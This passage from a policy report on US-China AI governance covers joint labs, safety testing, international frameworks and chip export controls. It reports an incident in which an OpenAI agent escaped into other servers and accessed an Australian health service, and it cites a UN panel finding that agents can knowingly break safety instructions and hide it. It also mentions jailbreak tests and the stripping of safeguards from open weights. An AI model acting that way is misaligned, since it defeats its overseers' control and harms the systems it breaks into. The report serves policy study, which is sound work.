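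MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the question out of the official talks because it is now too politically toxic in Washington. The two countries could share software fixes instead of the model. If Mythos finds a flaw in an open-source program that banks in New York and Shanghai use, publishing a fix protects them all. China would still depend on the Americans to decide which flaws to report and which to keep for spying.

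### A laboratory that both countries own

The most ambitious plan would give both countries the same model. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once, and neither could use a lead to dominate. But a simple promise to share isn't credible, because a government could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

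Goldstein and Salib's answer is OpenSeek, a jointly funded laboratory that would make a version of one model for each country. It would merge one of the best American laboratories with one of the best Chinese ones and hire the best researchers from both countries. As long as OpenSeek stayed ahead of every other laboratory, each government would know that it had the best model available. The two countries would also split the compute for running finished models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

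Proponents of joint development prefer it to a halt because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its uses in medicine and science, whereas building fewer missiles frees money for things like schools. They also expect a joint laboratory to be more careful than two laboratories racing each other.

Whether the plan removes the incentive to race depends on how likely a secret project is to overtake the laboratory. In the illustrative race game, being level is worth 50 to a government and a sole lead is worth 100. If a secret project costs 10 and failure leaves its government level, then cheating is worthwhile when the project has more than a 20% chance of getting ahead, leaving out the risk of catastrophe. The project's chance might well be higher than it seems, because the cheating government would start with OpenSeek's latest model and everything its own researchers had learned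 there, and would need only to improve on these and keep the result to itself.

The two governments would therefore have to monitor large clusters outside the laboratory by counting chips and looking for hidden data centres, as a treaty would also require. Working side by side would help a little, because an American researcher might notice if the best Chinese engineers stopped coming to work.

Staying ahead would also take a lot of compute. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's total, or about 4.3 million H100-equivalents on Stanford's figure. China has about 10%, or 1.7 million. Even if China gave the laboratory all its chips, the United States would have to add 2.6 million H100-equivalents for it to match Google.

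Washington would find the equal split even harder to accept. The United States now has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so an equal split of all of it would leave each with 41%. The United States would have to hand over more than two-fifths of its compute to a country it now bars from buying its best chips. If the split covered only the laboratory's own chips, China would still have far less compute outside the laboratory and would still fear domination.

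Shared development also conflicts with pacing, because a laboratory that has to be the best can't slow down while Google and Anthropic keep going. Unless the two governments also limited their own companies, they would replace a race between countries with a race against those companies. If they could agree on such limits and enforce them, they would already have most of what a treaty offers.

Goldstein and Salib treat leaks between American and Chinese staff as an advantage, since both sides are supposed to have the same knowledge. Theft by anyone else would be a serious danger, because the thief would get the strongest model in the world. If each country kept a copy of the model, and each copy had a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%.

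A single laboratory would also concentrate a great deal of power. Both national versions would come from the same base model, so a hidden fault could affect American and Chinese hospitals at once, and there would be no independent model of similar strength to check against. Other countries would have no say in governing the laboratory and no share of the compute. India or France might reasonably see OpenSeek as an agreement between two powers to stay dominant, and might start their own project or try to steal the model.

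A much smaller laboratory would avoid most of these problems. It could train and publish modest models for languages that companies neglect. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take about five weeks on 100 H100s, if each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That would cost roughly $210,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour. Some languages, such as Chichewa, have far less than a trillion tokens of digital text, so most of the money would have to be spent on collecting speech and writing. The laboratory would do nothing to slow the race, but it also wouldn't need to stay ahead of other developers.

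### Wide access and dangerous abilities

Wide access is easiest to combine with safety when the developer runs the model itself. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Safeguards like this don't work reliably once people have downloaded the weights, because they can remove the filter, train the model to stop refusing, and use it where the developer can't see.

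Some Chinese models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes an American government test that used jailbreaks, or tricks for getting past safeguards. A DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests in the test, compared with 8% for American models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Better training would stop casual users of DeepSeek's own service from getting such help, but a skilled criminal could undo that training.

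American controls on a closed model are useful only until an open-weight model can do the same things. After that, they mainly deny access to foreign defenders who obey the rules. How long US restrictions on a model like Mythos stay useful therefore depends partly on when Chinese companies release a comparable open-weight model, which gives the United States a selfish reason to care how China tests its models.

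Washington has not settled on a response. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the US framework for reviewing new models is voluntary and does not restrict open models after release. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that parts of the administration have wanted to ban Chinese models, although American companies increasingly use them to save money. A ban would be hard to enforce because anyone can copy the model files, and it would not remove them from computers in other countries.

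Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that governments could require every model to pass tests for assistance with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for loss of human control, before it enters their market. China could apply similar tests for its own reasons, so neither side would have to bargain. Open-weight models would have to be tested before release, because released copies can't be recalled.

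A model that fails a test could still be released later or in a modified form. A developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data and release a model trained on the rest. This is harder with hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing mistakes in code will usually be good at exploiting them. The developer could instead withhold the weights for, say, 90 days while software companies fix the flaws the model has found. A large American bank might install the fixes within a week, but a hospital in Malawi might take a year. The people who gain most from a free model could therefore also be the easiest to attack with it.

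## How other international AI frameworks compare

Malawi would have no say in a deal between the United States and China, but it has a vote at the United Nations. By late 2026, governments had set up at least eight wider frameworks that deal with AI, none of which limits how fast anyone develops it.

| Framework | Members | US and Chinese participation | Binding? | Which of the four risks | Means of checking |
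|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (for comparison) | Two | Both | No published duties | Loss of control | None published |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Experts from both | No | Mainly loss of control so far | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Open to both | No | Loss of control, bias, access | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | At least 34 signatories | China only | A treaty, but no announced limits on AI | Mainly access | None announced |
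| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten at its launch | US only | No | Loss of control, some bias | Joint tests of models |
| Council of Europe convention | European and other states | US signed but has not ratified; China outside | Yes, once a state ratifies | Mainly bias | Governments' own reports |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven countries and the EU | US only | No | Loss of control, bias | Companies' voluntary reports |
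| G20 Carolina Principles | G20 members | Both | No | None directly | None |
| Pax Silica | US and partners, including Japan and South Korea | US only | No | Access, for partners | None for AI safety |

No framework in the table covers race-driven spending, and Pax Silica may add to it, since its purpose is to secure chips, minerals and energy for American and allied AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has the only treaty in the table that creates legal duties about the use of AI. But those duties fall mainly on public authorities, and governments can exempt national security, so the treaty would do little about a laboratory racing to automate its research.

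### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The resolution that created them isn't binding, as BISI's *AI Governance Discussions in the UNGA* notes, and it leaves out military AI. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's experts in February 2026, though some of them are American.

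The Panel has worked quickly. At the start of July it reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). On 21 September it published a brief on OpenAI's July incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions that were present at once: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Careless cybersecurity, which is fairly easy to fix, was part of the explanation. The Panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to break safety instructions knowingly and hide what they did.

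The brief could help the two governments decide what to report through the incident channel. They have never said what makes an incident "serious". The Panel's three conditions would be a reasonable start, since neither Washington nor Beijing wrote them. An agent that pursued its own goal inside another company's servers would meet all three, but one that deleted its developer's files because of a typing error would not, even if the loss were expensive.

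But the Panel can't demand records from a company or enter a laboratory. It could study the July incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it. If a laboratory hid an escape, the Panel would have nothing to assess.

The Security Council, the only UN body that can issue orders to every country, held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to get. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The US and China both have a veto, so the Council can't impose a limit that either opposes.

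### China's organisation and the network without China

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026).

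WAICO could become useful for getting models, training courses and computing to poorer countries, but it seems less likely to produce limits on AI. China has not announced that WAICO will have the power to inspect laboratories, and cheap open-weight models are a large part of what Beijing can offer members. Strict pre-release testing of these models would slow the Chinese companies that make them. Washington is also unlikely to join a Shanghai-based organisation that includes Russia and Iran. The Center for American Progress calls WAICO Beijing's answer to Pax Silica.

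The network of AI safety institutes, the government offices that test advanced models, began in November 2024 without China. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two months earlier, in *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) had hoped that the network's first meeting would help keep China involved. China formed a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it is a coalition of research bodies, so it fits awkwardly into a network of government offices.

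The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its most useful work is joint testing, including a 2025 exercise that checked models' safeguards in ten languages.

Joint tests matter because two competent institutes can get very different results from the same model. Suppose a model breaks into a test server in 10% of attempts. An institute that gives it one try at each of 100 similar servers will report about 10 successes. An institute that gives it ten tries at each will report about 65, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or 35%. Unless the institutes agree on the number of tries, a government could conclude that one country's model is six times as dangerous as another's when the two are identical.

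The network can't stop a release or make a company hand over a model. China could still use the network's methods without joining. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), made in Paris on 9 November, six governments and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools. Chinese engineers could download anything in the repository. The most dangerous tests would have to stay out of it, so it can't replace private talks on biological weapons or hacking.

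### Agreement in the G7 and G20

The G7's Hiroshima process began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies can publish reports on how they follow it, but nobody inspects their laboratories to verify the reports. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the idea of a US-led coalition to shape AI rules also came up at this year's G7 meeting. They think such a coalition and WAICO should both stay separate from the talks with China.

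The G20 is more inclusive, and both powers accepted its Carolina Principles on 2 September 2026. Under the principles, governments should invest in basic research, help turn it into products, and encourage people to adopt technology they can trust, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Governments should also rely on existing rules for each industry where they can and write new ones only for novel problems, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

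The Center for American Progress sees an opening in the wording, since loss of control over AI is a novel problem. That is a fair reading, but the American government intended something else. A White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Kratsios added that accepting the principles did not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). China and the US had both agreed to the principles, which required almost nothing of either, but nine days after the meeting a commentary on a Chinese state website accused Washington of using them to serve its own interests (申, 2026, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算*).

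### What leaders asked for in September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, compared with five speeches four years earlier, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Finland and Norway led the most detailed appeal from governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission first signed it, and a day later the number of countries had reached 21 (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

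The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. Such an institution could provide the trigger that proposals for pacing need, but the signatories promised only to explore it. Neither the United States nor China was on the list of signatories, and France, Britain and Japan were also absent when Finland published it.

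The next day UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. French President Emmanuel Macron and Finnish President Alexander Stubb asked for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), who leads the Future of Life Institute, describes these responses in *Statement* and welcomes the appeals, but argues they are not practical enough. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies from its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements.

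A group of smaller countries could use access to their markets as leverage without waiting for the United States or China to act. If Germany, Canada, Australia and the other signatories all refused to admit an untested model, its developer would lose a lot of customers. This threat works best against a company that sells a finished model, and would be much weaker against one that kept its best model for internal research.

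Appeals for international AI agreements tend to set deadlines that governments ignore. In September 2025, scientists and former leaders called for an international agreement on clear red lines for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*. With less than a month left, governments have not agreed on any.

### Nuclear inspectors, missile silos and the ozone layer

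The International Atomic Energy Agency bases the frequency of its inspections on how quickly a country could cheat successfully. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. Because a country might turn separated plutonium into a weapon in weeks, the agency aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month. An AI agreement should set its inspections the same way. A large data centre could pass the MIRI treaty's training ceiling within hours, so inspectors would need instruments that run continuously.

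The comparison with plutonium fails in two ways. Taking plutonium from a store leaves less of it there, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The eight-kilogram figure for plutonium will also still be about right in ten years, while better training methods keep reducing the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model.

US-Soviet arms control shows the advantage and the drawback of limiting what each side can count. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which they could count using satellite photographs of silos. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already putting three warheads on some of its Minuteman missiles, the Soviet Union followed with its own multiple-warhead missiles, and both arsenals kept growing. A limit on chips would have the same weakness, since laboratories would work harder to get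 more from each chip.

Uncounted software can improve much faster than uncounted warheads could. New warheads took years of flight tests, which the other side could watch, and then years of factory work. A laboratory could start using a better training method on all its chips overnight without anyone outside seeing it.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made joining more attractive than staying out. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members. Poor countries got ten extra years to comply, and rich countries later paid into a fund to help them switch. Eventually every country joined. An AI agreement could similarly restrict access to chips, and the MIRI draft would normally deny them to non-members.

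Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips or chemicals, but not a download of an open-weight model. Industry also had reasonable substitutes for most of the chemicals, while a company that gives up a stronger model may have nothing equally good to sell. Measuring the atmosphere also helped scientists detect violations, but they can't detect secret AI research that way. In 2018 they noticed that levels of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were falling more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China.

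### Two countries or many?

A negotiation between two governments has fewer vetoes than one among many. Suppose each government has an 80% chance of accepting a given draft, and they decide independently. Two governments would both accept it 64% of the time, all five permanent members of the Security Council 33% of the time, and a group of ten governments 11% of the time. In practice, governments influence each other and can redraft a text that fails, so the chance of agreement would fall less steeply as more governments join. Organisations can also decide by majority, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of smaller states restrict its laboratories.

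Two governments can also move faster. The UN's advisory body called for global governance of AI in 2023, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, and the scientific panel that followed produced its first report in the summer of 2026. Washington and Beijing announced the incident channel five days after Bessent made his proposal public, though they had settled very few of the details.

Two countries can also keep secrets more easily than a large group can. A warning about an escaped AI agent might have to describe an unpatched software flaw, and that information would be much more likely to leak if it went to 34 governments instead of one.

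The strongest reason to start with the United States and China is that they have most of the world's AI compute and its best models, so a limit that excluded either country would leave out one of the two leading developers.

The rest of the world still holds at least a tenth of the compute, which by Stanford's figure is enough for 17 data centres of 100,000 H100s each. American companies own some of this compute, and the US government could bind them, but the remainder might let a third country catch up during a long halt.

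A register of chips would also be missing a lot unless the Dutch company ASML, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's memory makers took part, and neither the United States nor China can send inspectors into their factories without permission.

AI accidents can harm countries outside a channel between Washington and Beijing. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health statistics service in June, such a channel would not have required anyone to tell Australia. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

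States that had no part in making a rule may also refuse to follow it. India rejected the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep their weapons and forbade everyone else to get them, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A US-China agreement that let the two countries keep the best models and required others to stop developing them would invite the same objection.

How many countries an agreement needs depends on its purpose. The US and China can start warning each other or comparing sandbox tests on their own, and waiting for others would only delay this. A long halt to large training runs needs the chip-making countries almost from the beginning. A deal between only the US and China on unequal access to AI would leave out the people it was supposed to help.

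### Opening a bilateral deal to others

The incident channel would be the easiest part to extend to other countries. After Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a convention on nuclear accidents. It requires a country to notify any state that the radiation might reach, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Washington and Beijing could adopt a similar rule for AI, requiring the country whose model escaped to also warn any country the model has attacked. They could leave the software flaw out of that warning until engineers had fixed it.

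Exchanges of testing methods could widen more gradually. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the bilateral talks might grow into what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network, in which specialist regulators from many countries stay in regular contact. They want it to remain strictly non-regulatory. The existing network of institutes could invite Chinese engineers to one joint test, perhaps on language, before anyone discussed membership. The US government might refuse even that, but the engineers would reveal little by taking part.

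In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, with shared definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. A light compact like this could offer other countries whatever definitions the United States and China had agreed on. The Center for American Progress expects that Washington would want to consult its allies before seriously considering any joint mechanism with Beijing. Early consultation would let Japan or the Netherlands object while the text could still change. If the two powers won't engage at all, the Center wants other countries, companies and civil society to keep the discussion going until they do.

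The United States and China could seek a binding rule through the UN Security Council. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could similarly ban giving such groups AI models that can design a pathogen, if Washington and Beijing agreed and Britain, France and Russia didn't veto the rule. The ban would apply to every state without 190 separate ratifications. This would be quick, but countries that had no say would resent it, and the Council has few ways to check whether they comply.

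The United States and China could write a treaty and invite others to sign. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did this with the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 countries signed within about two months. Most of them had no bomb to test, so they gave up little by signing. France and China wanted to test and refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. An AI treaty would face the same problem with any country that had the chips and engineers to build its own frontier model. The United States and China would need to bring those countries into the negotiations early, and would probably have to offer them access to strong models in return for not building their own.

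## Political obstacles in Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would have to want an AI treaty themselves before they could invite other countries to sign one. Both governments want to lead in AI and avoid a disaster, and so far they have agreed only to measures that don't slow either of them down.

### Washington wants to talk and keep racing

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, also strongly advocates racing. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won, and that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). About a week later he was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing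 (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026).

These statements are consistent if Bessent wants to cooperate only on dangers that the two countries can address without slowing AI development. After the September summit, he suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In his November speech, he likewise covered testing and incidents but did not commit to slowing development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). An official with these views can fully support the incident channel but would accept a pause only if convinced that China would keep to it.

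Trump is harder to predict. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, but said AI's harmful elements needed careful management, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). He also told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their rapport could help them reach a deal quickly, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next president might not feel bound by it.

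### Congress and the laboratories

A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually drop them just as easily.

Many members of Congress want tougher chip controls than the administration does. The House has passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. According to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Senate bills would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China, have the Commerce Department track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. If Congress could block licences, a president could no longer promise Beijing chips in return for a limit on training. But chip tracking would make such a limit easier to check.

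The Democrats won Congress in November, and it is unclear how this will affect AI talks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help Trump politically after the Republican losses. AI will therefore have to compete with farm trade for the presidents' time. Before the Shenzhen summit, US officials said the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

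American AI labs have made their own calls to pace AI development harder for Beijing to believe. On 14 May, the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, Anthropic published a paper urging tighter export controls. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the timing inexplicable. In September, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued for a global slowdown and urged Washington to curb Chinese AI. China's foreign ministry objected two days later, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An expert quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) called Amodei's remarks "hostile" and "groundless".

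Amodei's two positions are consistent, since a company can prefer that everyone slow down and still want its own country to be ahead if that doesn't happen. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the slowdown was meant mainly for China.

### Beijing's fear of losing control, and of being held back

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that reckless competition between countries in AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. A later edition adds that Xi called in July 2026 for constant improvement in the measures that prevent loss of control. MIRI wants a treaty and collected these statements to show that China might be willing, so they are not a representative sample.

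The Center for American Progress gives a better reason to think Beijing's concern is real. The Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party would therefore have reason to worry even if it had no goodwill towards the United States.

Chinese experts who favour cooperation generally insist that it be reciprocal. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that both countries may become less secure if each seeks safety through a technological lead. She wants the two sides to exchange incident reports, model-testing methods and red-teaming practices.

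Beijing has not said publicly what it wants from the official talks. Tsinghua CISS warns that this lets the United States set much of the agenda. It also criticises Washington for talking about shared risks while adding sanctions and export controls. In July, Chinese officials were still asking what the talks would cover, partly to decide whom to send, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

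Precise commitments also take a long time to negotiate. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says the single sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to break with Moscow to agree. Rules on training would need much more than one sentence, and at McGuire's rate of a doubling every four months, models would become eight times as capable during even a one-year negotiation.

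### The two conditions

On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, set out two conditions for the September talks. Chinese officials often use the account to signal policy. Much of the post attacked Anthropic, citing a Chinese ministry's warning that the company's programming tool, Claude Code, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026).

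The first condition was that the two sides jointly separate security threats from technological competition. This is sensible, but many technologies involve both. A model like Mythos, for example, can help repair software or break into it. Beijing might also argue that chip sales are only a matter of competition and that Washington should stop restricting them. It would be easier to classify harms than technologies. For example, the two governments could agree that a model able to shut down a power grid without human help is a threat, whoever built it, and that a model that writes code more cheaply is not.

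The second condition was that Washington show its rules bind American companies too, by investigating them, disclosing how they identify users and having third parties audit them. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets most of this condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the July hack, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. The Center's assessment is somewhat generous, since the federal system for reviewing models was still secret when it wrote. The audits promised in the White House accord of late September bring the United States closer to meeting the condition. If the condition were applied fairly, it would also require outside audits of Chinese laboratories.

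The talks went ahead three weeks after the post, before Washington had met either condition, so the conditions look more like an opening bid than a firm requirement. The suspicion behind them will probably last longer. Bloomberg reported that the post described American proposals for "control" as a way to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. The suspicion has some basis, since Anthropic and McGuire have both argued publicly for widening the American lead, and McGuire wants to do it before negotiating limits.

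### Chips

American policy on chips has moved in both directions this year. In January the Commerce Department's export control office revised its licensing policy to let officials consider sales of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The ceiling is 21,000 in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The H200 scores about 15,800 and Nvidia's newer B200 about 36,000.

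On 16 November the same office restricted remote access to the best chips, so that Chinese companies couldn't get round the ban by renting them in other countries. Tang reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba now have to identify their end users. Exporters also need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the office sees a higher risk of diversion.

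The rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, for some kinds of data-centre access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If each H200 delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take 31 years on that many chips. A Chinese company could still do a lot of useful work below the threshold, but it would have to combine many such rentals to train a frontier model.

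The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them in overseas data centres. SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about one kilowatt per H100, including cooling, that would equal 1.5 million H100s, so the earlier controls failed to stop a large number of chips from reaching China.

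China's foreign ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security formally published the rule on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*). The talks have nonetheless survived the chip dispute so far. Xi had gone to the airport to welcome Trump, which Ng says he had never done for a foreign leader before.

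Early 2027 will be a harder test because the trade truce expires on 10 January and cloud companies have until 17 February to get licences or cut off the customers the rule covers. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which chipmakers need, as it did in autumn 2025. The economic officials responsible for the AI talks would then be busy with a trade dispute.

### Copied models, open weights and Taiwan

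American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of copying their models by distillation. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. China's commerce ministry denies that Chinese firms distil American models on an industrial scale and says Washington is politicising the issue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026).

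The accusations make it harder for American companies to let Chinese engineers test their models, since the answers could also serve as training data. This risk is manageable, because a sandbox test with 1,000 runs would yield very little training data compared with 16 million exchanges, and the two sides could compare results without giving each other access to their models. Distillation is a more serious obstacle to a pause than to testing. American companies would want proof that Chinese laboratories weren't using the time to copy existing models, and Chinese laboratories would want to know why they couldn't buy access like other customers.

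The US administration considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but had not done so by September, after American technology companies objected. If it asked Beijing to stop a dangerous release while leaving those models unrestricted in the United States, Chinese officials could cite the second of the August conditions. Testing every model, as Just Security suggests, would avoid this problem.

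A crisis over Taiwan could suddenly end the talks, even though Taiwan has little to do with AI safety. If the yearly chance of a serious rupture, over Taiwan or anything else, were 10% (an invented figure), a six-month pause would have a 95% chance of avoiding one, but a ten-year halt would have only a 35% chance. Long agreements therefore need rules for keeping inspections and warnings going during a crisis.

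### Do export controls give leverage?

The 2015 agreement on cyber theft is the best argument that pressure works. Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that summer. Beijing sent a senior security official to the United States in early September, and the two presidents announced the agreement about two weeks later.

Governments can also bargain over chip and technology controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted list. Six weeks later it suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025). The deal didn't require Beijing to promise anything about AI safety in return. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless Washington extended it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of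 End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

The argument against relying on export controls is that they push Beijing to do without American chips and to distrust what Americans say about AI safety. In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China. As China works to replace American chips, the controls give Washington less leverage each year.

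A more basic problem is that many supporters of the export controls don't want to trade them. Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal and thinks a grand bargain to relax the AI competition would be neither realistic nor desirable. That may be the right policy for preserving an American lead, but Washington can't use the controls to win concessions if it refuses to loosen them.

Beijing would also need to trust the offer. Suppose China values better access to chips at 30 and the loss from accepting a pause at 20. It should accept only if it thinks Washington is at least two-thirds likely to keep the access open. Beijing would find that harder to believe if Congress could block licences.

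Rented chips would be the best thing for Washington to offer, because an American company could cut off access to a data centre in Malaysia within minutes if China broke an agreement, whereas it couldn't take back chips already sold to Beijing. The data centre's operator would also know who its customers were, which would help inspectors. The November rule blocked much of this rental, but it allows licences, so Washington could gradually allow it again as China kept its side of a deal.

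Export controls could give Washington some leverage in negotiating a limit on AI training, but only if the president is willing and able to relax them. They are much less useful in narrow safety talks, because both sides already have reasons to take part and new restrictions mainly give Beijing a reason to cancel.

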